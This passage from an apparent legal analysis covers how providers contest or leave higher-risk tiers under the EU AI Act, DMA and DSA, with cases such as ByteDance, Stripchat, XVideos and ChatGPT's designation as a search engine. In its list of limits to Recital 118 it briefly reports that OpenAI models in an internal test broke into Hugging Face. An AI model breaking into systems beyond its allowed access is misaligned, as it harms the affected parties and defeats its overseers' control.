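A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines leave little room for this because they exclude arguments based on *mitigations*, the measures a provider takes or plans to take to reduce risk. If a chatbot refuses to discuss pathogens because of a filter, the model behind it still poses the risk. The provider has to keep the filter working and can use it to meet its duties, but the filter doesn't exempt the provider from them.

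The line between a mitigation and a characteristic of the model is not always clear. A developer that removes virology papers from the training data has taken a safety measure, but it may also have limited the model's capability in virology. The guidelines exclude mitigations as a ground for exemption, yet they list data curation among the facts that may affect capability. The developer would do better to present the missing papers as evidence of what the model cannot do. Even then, a gap in one field would not prove that the model lacks high-impact capabilities overall.

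#### Duties during and after the assessment

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it rejects them, the provider has been subject to the duties since the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the Commission informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a provider with a good case may still have to assess risks and report incidents for months.

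Even after the Commission accepts a provider's arguments against designation, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the provider learns that its information was seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII, for instance if thousands of businesses start to use it.

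The guidelines set a high standard of proof. The Commission will ask whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption of high-impact capabilities. That word is not in Article 52 but appears in the equivalent provision of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which already has a record of decisions and judgments.

### How companies have rebutted the DMA's user threshold

The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers once it has enough users from both groups. Under Article 3(5), the company can argue that, exceptionally, its service is not such a gateway, given the circumstances in which it operates.

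In September 2023, the Commission accepted this argument from Google, Microsoft and Samsung and did not designate Gmail, Outlook.com or Samsung's web browser, although they met the thresholds. A service with a large audience may not be a gateway. For example, a business can write to a Gmail user from any email service, whereas a seller who wants to reach shoppers on a marketplace has to use that marketplace.

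ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not dispute that it met the DMA's thresholds, but argued that it lacked the significant impact, gateway role and lasting position the DMA requires of a gatekeeper. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the required number. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments and designated it on 5 September 2023, about nine weeks after the company had notified its figures.

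#### The standard of proof

In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), the General Court described two stages for assessing a company's arguments against the presumption. If the arguments do not manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission may reject them at once. If they do, it may open a *market investigation*, a longer inquiry into the company's position. At the first stage, the company therefore needs to raise more than ordinary doubt that its service is a gateway, but does not have to prove conclusively that it is not.

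ByteDance complained that the Commission had demanded "convincing" evidence and had dismissed arguments that were not expressed in figures. The Commission replied that it had considered such arguments if they related directly to the thresholds. The Court found it artificial to separate quantitative from qualitative evidence, since figures often support a qualitative argument, but it still dismissed ByteDance's action on 17 July 2024.

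ByteDance appealed. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in May 2026, the company argued that the Commission was applying the presumptions so aggressively that they caught challengers as well as established companies. The Commission replied that the law was meant to catch fast-growing platforms before they became untouchable. According to Punto Informatico, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended in October that the Court dismiss the appeal. The Court is not bound by this advice but usually follows it.

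Meta's case over Marketplace was the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation, according to Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), although the court upheld the designation of its messaging app, Messenger. The judgment did not make the presumptions easier to rebut, because the Commission still has to investigate only if a company's arguments manifestly call them into question.

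| | DSA | DMA | AI Act, compute presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company above the threshold argue that it is an exception? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What does it have to address? | Not applicable | Whether the service is really a gateway | Whether the model really presents systemic risk |
| What happens if it raises serious doubts? | Not applicable | The Commission can accept them or open a market investigation | The Commission accepts or rejects them; Article 52 has no investigation stage |
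| Do the extra duties apply in the meantime? | No, they follow designation | No, they follow designation | Yes |

The DMA uses "manifestly" in the test for whether the Commission can reject an argument without investigating it. The guidelines use the same word in the test for the final decision on a model, although Article 52 has no second stage at which a provider that had raised serious doubt could go on to prove its case. A provider could argue in court that this standard is stricter than the Act. The Commission could answer that Article 52(3) is at least as demanding, because under it the provider must "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk.

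The DMA's record also weakens the argument that a rebuttable threshold would make designation under the DSA too slow. The Commission dealt with ByteDance's objections in about nine weeks. ByteDance's lawsuit has lasted three years, but Amazon and Zalando have also spent years in court under the DSA, which allows no rebuttal.

### Leaving the DSA's upper tier

Under Article 33(5) of the DSA, the Commission must end a designation, just as it had to make one, if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. A service that averages 40 million users for eleven months and then rises to 46 million has to start the year again. The extra duties end four months after the Commission notifies the provider, according to Prighter's copy of Article 33.

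A service can drop below the threshold because it loses users or because somebody finds a better way to count them.

#### Stripchat

Stripchat lost its designation because of revised estimates. Similarweb's data had led to the designation, but seven months later, in July 2024, the company revised its figures to clearly below 45 million, according to Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA*. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025, only ten months after the revision, so the required year below the threshold presumably included earlier months for which Similarweb had corrected its estimates.

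Stripchat's operator, Technius, continued its lawsuit against the original decision. Ending a designation affects only the future, while an annulled decision is treated as if it had never been adopted. Biometric Update notes that Technius could recover the supervisory fees it had paid if the decision were annulled. The General Court agreed that Technius still had an interest in a ruling, according to the headnotes published by InfoEUROPA, but it dismissed the action on 14 October 2026.

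The Court upheld Stripchat's designation, which had already ended, and did not bring it back. Stripchat therefore remains outside the top tier and does not have to meet the extra duties, contrary to what Punto Informatico concluded. Technius can still appeal.

The company still faces consequences from its former designation. In March 2026, ten months after ending the designation, the Commission accused Stripchat and three other pornography sites of failing to properly assess the risks to children, according to The Star's *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026). Only designated services must assess systemic risks, so this accusation must concern the period when Stripchat was designated. Fines under the DSA can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Technius is also contesting a supervisory fee that the Commission set in November 2025,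 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat*.

Meta's Marketplace case followed a similar course with the opposite result. The Commission had withdrawn that designation a year before the General Court annulled it, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026). A company may therefore leave a designation or win a challenge to it without doing the other.

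#### XVideos

The European Commission designated XVideos on the same day as Stripchat. XVideos had declared about 150 million monthly users in 2023. It declared 84 million in August 2024 and 31 million in February 2025.

Its operator attributed the four-fifths drop in its reported audience to earlier overcounting. It said that many visitors use private browsing, which stops a site from recognising them when they return, so it had counted the same people repeatedly. It said it had known that it was above 45 million and had "simply published the highest figure" to avoid speculation. Later it found a way to produce more realistic figures and concluded that almost 40 percent of its EU users visit in private sessions.

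This explanation is arithmetically possible. If XVideos has 31 million users and 40 percent of them browse privately, those 12.4 million people would each have had to appear as about 11 different visitors a month to produce a count of 150 million. That is plausible for a site that people visit every few days.

XVideos's sister site, XNXX, gave the same reason for a drop from 77 million to 46 million users. The correction therefore removed about 40 percent of XNXX's declared users but 63 percent of XVideos's in the same six months. The two audiences may differ, or XVideos may also have lost users, but the Commission has good reason to ask for the calculation.

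The DSA allows providers to remove duplicates from their user counts, but not to deduct people who left after one page, as Stripchat had done earlier. But Article 33(5) depends on how many users a service actually has, and a provider's declaration does not settle that. *EU Group Says Porn VLOPs Fall Short in Risk Assessments* (McGrady, 2026) still described the three largest pornography platforms, including XVideos, as very large online platforms in July 2026, 17 months after XVideos declared 31 million users. The operator's lawsuit against the original designation was still pending in February 2026.

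The Stripchat and XVideos cases seem to differ mainly in who revised the user figures. Similarweb, an outside firm whose data the Commission had used, corrected Stripchat's numbers, while XVideos corrected its own. A provider that wants to end its designation by counting users with a new method will probably need independent data or a method the Commission can check. Counting carefully from the beginning may also help, because a company that once published a deliberately high figure has to explain later why the lower one is right.

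### Leaving the AI Act's systemic-risk class

#### Models designated under Annex XIII

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 52(5) requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

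Such reasons could arise if newer models have overtaken the designated one, most of its business customers have left, or the provider has removed the ability that worried the Commission. A correction of old data fits the wording less well. Suppose the Commission designated a model partly because it had 12,000 business users, and the provider later discovers that duplicate accounts had inflated the number and the true figure was always 7,000. Only the discovery is new, so the provider would be safer if it challenged the designation in court within the time limit as well as requesting reassessment.

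Leaving a designation this way is also less certain than under the DSA. The Commission must take the request into account but is not required to reassess the model. However, the provider can apply after six months, while a platform must stay below the threshold for a year. The shorter wait suits models because they become outdated quickly.

#### Models presumed to be capable because of their compute

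Article 52(5) covers only designations under Article 52(4), which are based on Annex XIII, so it does not apply to models that are in the class because of their training compute. Unlike a platform's user count, a model's cumulative training compute can never fall. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 will still be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2035, however outdated it is by then.

The gap can lead to similar models being treated differently. Suppose company A notifies the Commission of such a model in 2025, when it is among the best, and does not contest the classification. In 2028, company B trains a model with the same compute and abilities, which are by then unremarkable. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", so B has a good chance of rebutting the classification. A's model stays in the class even though it is no more capable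 or dangerous than B's.

The argument for this result that a dangerous model does not become harmless when a better one appears does not fit the Act's relative standard. It would also be a reason to keep B's model in the class.

The Act offers some support for letting a model lose its designation. Article 51 classifies a model as systemic-risk if it *has* high-impact capabilities, so a model that has clearly fallen behind the frontier arguably no longer qualifies, whatever its training compute. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date, which makes most sense if models can be removed from it.

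But Company A has no procedure for getting a decision on this argument. It could write to the Commission, which has no express duty to answer within a set time. It could stop carrying out the extra duties, risking a fine, and defend itself if the Commission objected. It could withdraw the model from the market, although people would still have any copies they had already downloaded. Or it could hope that the Commission raises the compute threshold, which would help only if the new threshold were above 3 × 10^25.

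The problem may stay small for many developers, because they retire old models within a year or two. It is more serious for models that companies have built into long-lived products, such as medical or industrial software, and for open models that stay in use for years. The Commission has said it will update its guidelines as technology develops, and it could use an update to let providers submit new arguments once their models have fallen behind newer ones, on the same terms as Article 52(5).

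## ChatGPT: one product under both triggers

The size of ChatGPT's audience has put the service in the DSA's upper tier, and the AI Act's capability test applies to the GPT models that generate its answers. The service and the models are hard to separate because people use ChatGPT both to find what others have published and to talk to a model, often in the same conversation.

### From 120 million users to a designation

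OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. On 21 October 2025 it declared about 120.4 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, as Kroet (2025) reported in *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*. The next day, a Commission spokesperson said that an assessment had begun. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission hoped to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission had still not decided in late April, when OpenAI declared about 159 million users, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

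The Commission designated ChatGPT four months later, on 31 August, using OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users. That put it between the two search engines already on the list, Google Search with 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million, according to Rijo. ChatGPT's figure has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

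OpenAI has to comply with the extra duties "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Rijo gives effectively the same deadline, the end of December, but MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which would leave OpenAI three months instead of the four that the DSA allows.

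### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The obstacle to designating ChatGPT was its type of service, since OpenAI's user figure had already been above the threshold for ten months when the Commission acted. Only online platforms and search engines can enter the DSA's upper tier, and the law entered into force two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Article 3(j), quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, defines an online search engine by three features:

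- It is an intermediary service.
- Users can enter a query on any subject to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language.
- It returns results "in any format" in which people can find information related to their query.

#### The case for the label

ChatGPT easily meets the third feature, since a paragraph of prose is a format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, make a good case that it also meets the second. ChatGPT can search the live web and summarise what it finds, with links. Some websites block it, but Google's coverage is also incomplete, at about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages by one estimate they cite. ChatGPT relies partly on other companies' search technology, but the definition does not require a search engine to build its own index.

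Their best evidence is Recital 119 of the AI Act, which gives an example of how an AI system can provide an online search engine. The example is a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output from them. A recital in one law cannot amend another, but this one shows how the EU's lawmakers understood the term "online search engine" in 2024.

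Established search engines such as Google and Bing now also show AI-written summaries with their results. If composing an answer disqualified a service, Google Search would be partly outside the definition.

*Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) adds an economic argument, citing research that people click through to sources 95.7 percent less often from chatbots than from traditional search, which deprives publishers of readers. It treats this harm as relevant to designation, but under Article 33 only the type of service and its audience matter. The figure also partly supports the case against designation, because a service whose users rarely visit the websites it draws on is less obviously an intermediary.

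#### The case against it

An intermediary handles other people's information. The DSA names three kinds of intermediary service: those that transmit information, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services. It does not assign search engines to any of them.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines, including ChatGPT, are hosts. Hacker and colleagues had objected in 2023 that a host stores what its users provide, whereas a generative model produces the text itself. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that this objection applies to ChatGPT's answers, but reply that ChatGPT also stores its users' prompts and their *custom GPTs*, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can share. Their argument is sound for custom GPTs but too broad for prompts, because it would also make a bank a host if it saved its customers' messages.

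ChatGPT's role is simpler to see from the websites' side. When it searches, it passes on information that publishers have put online, much as Google does. That makes it an intermediary in the ordinary sense, though it is unclear which of the DSA's three kinds it is.

This reasoning does not cover answers that ChatGPT gives from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse would include them, because a model retrieves facts from its parameters much like looking them up in an index. On their reading, a chatbot with no internet connection could be an online search engine. But Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and parameters are not websites.

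In its brief published reasoning, the Commission noted that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest this description. The first court judgment on whether a chatbot can be a search engine may therefore come from a case about another company's product.

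#### Why not a platform?

The Commission could have considered designating ChatGPT as an online platform instead. Custom GPTs probably meet that definition, because any registered user can find and open the public ones. However, OpenAI does not publish how many people use custom GPTs, and ordinary conversations are private, so it would have been hard to show that 45 million people use ChatGPT as a platform.

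Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives another reason to avoid the platform label. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal material their users upload, and calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content. This risk is real but limited, because the DSA's hosting exemption covers information that users provide, and a court could still have held that OpenAI provides the answers.

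#### A possible step towards the DMA

The search-engine label may also matter under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which lists online search engines, but not generative AI, among the services that can make a company a gatekeeper. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, therefore think that a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched", provided the company meets the DMA's thresholds, which they call a heavier test than the one in the DSA.

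Search Engine Journal reports that a Commission decision of July 2026 requires Google to share search data with rivals, including chatbots that search the web if they count as search engines under the DMA. But the DMA's usual presumption of gatekeeper status requires three years of sufficient user numbers. ChatGPT has had web search only since late 2024, so the presumption is unlikely to apply before 2028. The Commission could designate it sooner only after a market investigation.

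### Search, chat and the users OpenAI counted

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but OpenAI's user figures cover only what it calls "ChatGPT search". OpenAI told Euractiv that the figures exclude all other use, according to PYMNTS. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps, MLex reported.

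Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network, not its private messages. In their view, the extra duties clearly apply to the search function, and the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. But Article 34(1) also requires a provider to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may be such a system.

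That argument is strong when search and chat are part of the same exchange. Users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT can start a web search automatically, depending on the question. Suppose someone asks for the latest safety advice on a medicine, and ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds. The user then asks whether to stop taking the tablets, and ChatGPT answers without a new search. The second answer still relies on the earlier search results and could do more harm than the first, so a risk assessment that ignored it would be of little use.

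The argument is weaker for conversations that never involve the web, such as when a lonely user tells ChatGPT about his day. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the designation does not cover such conversations.

#### How many users the search count leaves out

Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, since users do not control when it searches. OpenAI's narrower count fits the DSA better, because an active recipient of a search engine must both submit a query and see search results.

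The two counts may be closer than they seem. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries. If each query independently had that chance of triggering a search, someone who sent five queries in a month would have a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one. But users differ, and someone who uses ChatGPT only to polish emails may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU audience, but OpenAI does not publish the total.

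The choice of counting method made no difference to ChatGPT's designation, though it could affect the supervisory fee. It could determine whether a smaller rival is designated. A chatbot with 60 million monthly users, of whom 40 million see search results, would be below the threshold on OpenAI's method and above it on Lorente and Gardhouse's.

#### Duties written for lists of links

Some of the extra duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. Designated services must offer users recommendations that are not based on profiling. On Roblox, that means ranking games another way. ChatGPT blends the sources it selects into one answer, so it is harder to tell what it has ranked. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users turn off ChatGPT's memory of past sessions could satisfy the rule. Even with memory off, ChatGPT will still use personal details that a user mentions earlier in the same conversation,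 such as an illness and an employer.

Advertising raises a similar problem. On 24 August 2026, a week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements beneath ChatGPT's answers in 31 markets. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want to appear. The DSA requires a public archive to show the main parameters used to target particular groups of people. OpenAI could argue that the hints describe conversations and not people, and Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines that rule out this argument. If the archive omitted the hints, researchers could not see whether a company had asked to appear in conversations about depression, for example.

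### Models inside a designated service

ChatGPT keeps its DSA designation when OpenAI replaces the model behind it, but the AI Act classifies each model separately, regardless of how many people use ChatGPT.

A model can also come under the DSA as part of someone else's service. In October 2025, the Commission said that large AI models could be covered if companies integrate them into another service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X that includes Grok, its built-in chatbot. Grok did not need 45 million users of its own because X was already designated.

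Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses the resulting overlap. A model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, and the corresponding duties under the AI Act should be "presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model. The presumption is meant to spare a company from assessing the same risk twice.

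For OpenAI, this offers less relief than it may seem to:

- The presumption covers only *corresponding* duties, mainly those to assess and reduce risks. The DSA has no equivalent of the duty to protect a model's weights against theft.
- Some dangers arise outside the service. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, and no risk assessment of ChatGPT search would have examined them.
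- OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies. An assessment of ChatGPT says little about what those companies' customers do with them.
- The presumption appears in a recital, which cannot override the clear duties in the Act's articles.

OpenAI would also have trouble arguing for both a narrow designation and a broad presumption. If the DSA covered only ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI's risk assessment under that law could hardly show that the model is safe in conversations that don't use search.

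The Commission enforces both sets of systemic-risk duties, which should make them easier to coordinate. Since the 2026 amendment, its AI Office also supervises AI systems that constitute a designated search engine, as ChatGPT now appears to.

### A slanted answer before an election

Political bias illustrates how the two laws' roles differ. During an election campaign, a chatbot might consistently describe one party's tax plans more favourably than another's, even though nobody intended this and each answer is lawful.

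If ChatGPT does so because its search function favours partisan websites, the DSA clearly applies. Article 34 covers risks to elections, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the DSA's recitals name algorithmic curation as a source of risk. They apply this to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI would have to look for the bias and reduce it, and outside researchers could request data to check.

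If the bias comes from training and appears in answers without a search, the DSA applies only if the chat function is a related system. The AI Act may also apply if the model is in the systemic-risk class. The Act's recitals mention harmful bias, but its definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model could have the same bias. The provider could therefore argue that the bias is not a systemic risk under the AI Act.

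| Where the slanted answer appears | DSA systemic-risk duties | AI Act systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in an answer based on a web search | Apply to OpenAI | May apply if the model is in the class; recital 118 may treat them as fulfilled |
| ChatGPT, in an answer from training alone | Disputed | May apply if the model is in the class |
| A small company's app that runs on a systemic-risk model | Do not apply | May apply to the model's developer |
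| A small company's app that runs on a modest model | Do not apply | Do not apply, unless the Commission designates the model |

The DSA addresses this risk better wherever it applies, because it explicitly covers elections and does not require the provider's model to be advanced. The AI Act adds most in the third row, where only the developer can correct the bias at its source. For the small app built on a less advanced model, neither law requires anyone to look for the bias as a systemic risk.

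### Two other chatbots

ChatGPT combines a very large audience with its developer's own models. Other chatbots may have only one of these.

#### A capable chatbot with few EU users

Suppose a company trains a leading model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it through a chatbot that searches the web and has 3 million monthly users in the EU. Real services can have even fewer users. DuckDuckGo estimates on its *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page that its chatbot, Duck.ai, had 0.6 million in June 2026, with a margin of error about as large as the estimate.

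The chatbot may be an online search engine with ordinary duties under the DSA, but it has far too few users for designation. Under the AI Act, the model is at 20 times the compute threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties, even if people in the EU rarely use the chatbot. This makes sense for dangers such as cyberattacks, which a single user can cause. The company gets no relief under Recital 118, because the model is not part of a designated service.

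#### A popular chatbot built on another firm's model

Suppose a company has 70 million monthly users in the EU but no model of its own. It buys access from a developer whose model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the compute threshold.

If at least 45 million of a chatbot's users see search results, the Commission must designate the chatbot as a search engine. Its operator must then assess the risks of a model that it cannot retrain. The operator can still change the model's instructions, adjust which sources the search function prioritizes or switch to another supplier. It becomes the model's provider only if it modifies the model heavily.

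The developer has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model under Annex XIII. The 70 million people would be relevant to that decision, although the annex is unclear about whether to include users who are registered only with the chatbot's operator.

If the developer's model were above 10^25 FLOP, then under a literal reading of recital 118 the developer would be presumed to have met some of its duties because the model is embedded in a designated service, even though a different company runs that service and assesses its risks. The operator may never have seen the model's weights or training data. A more sensible reading would limit the presumption to risks that the operator can assess.

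The result also depends on the search function. Without it, the chatbot would not search websites, and its private conversations would not make it a platform, so it could keep all 70 million users without qualifying for the DSA's upper tier. If it also ran on the smaller model, neither trigger would apply automatically, and only an individual decision under Annex XIII could bring the model into the systemic-risk class.
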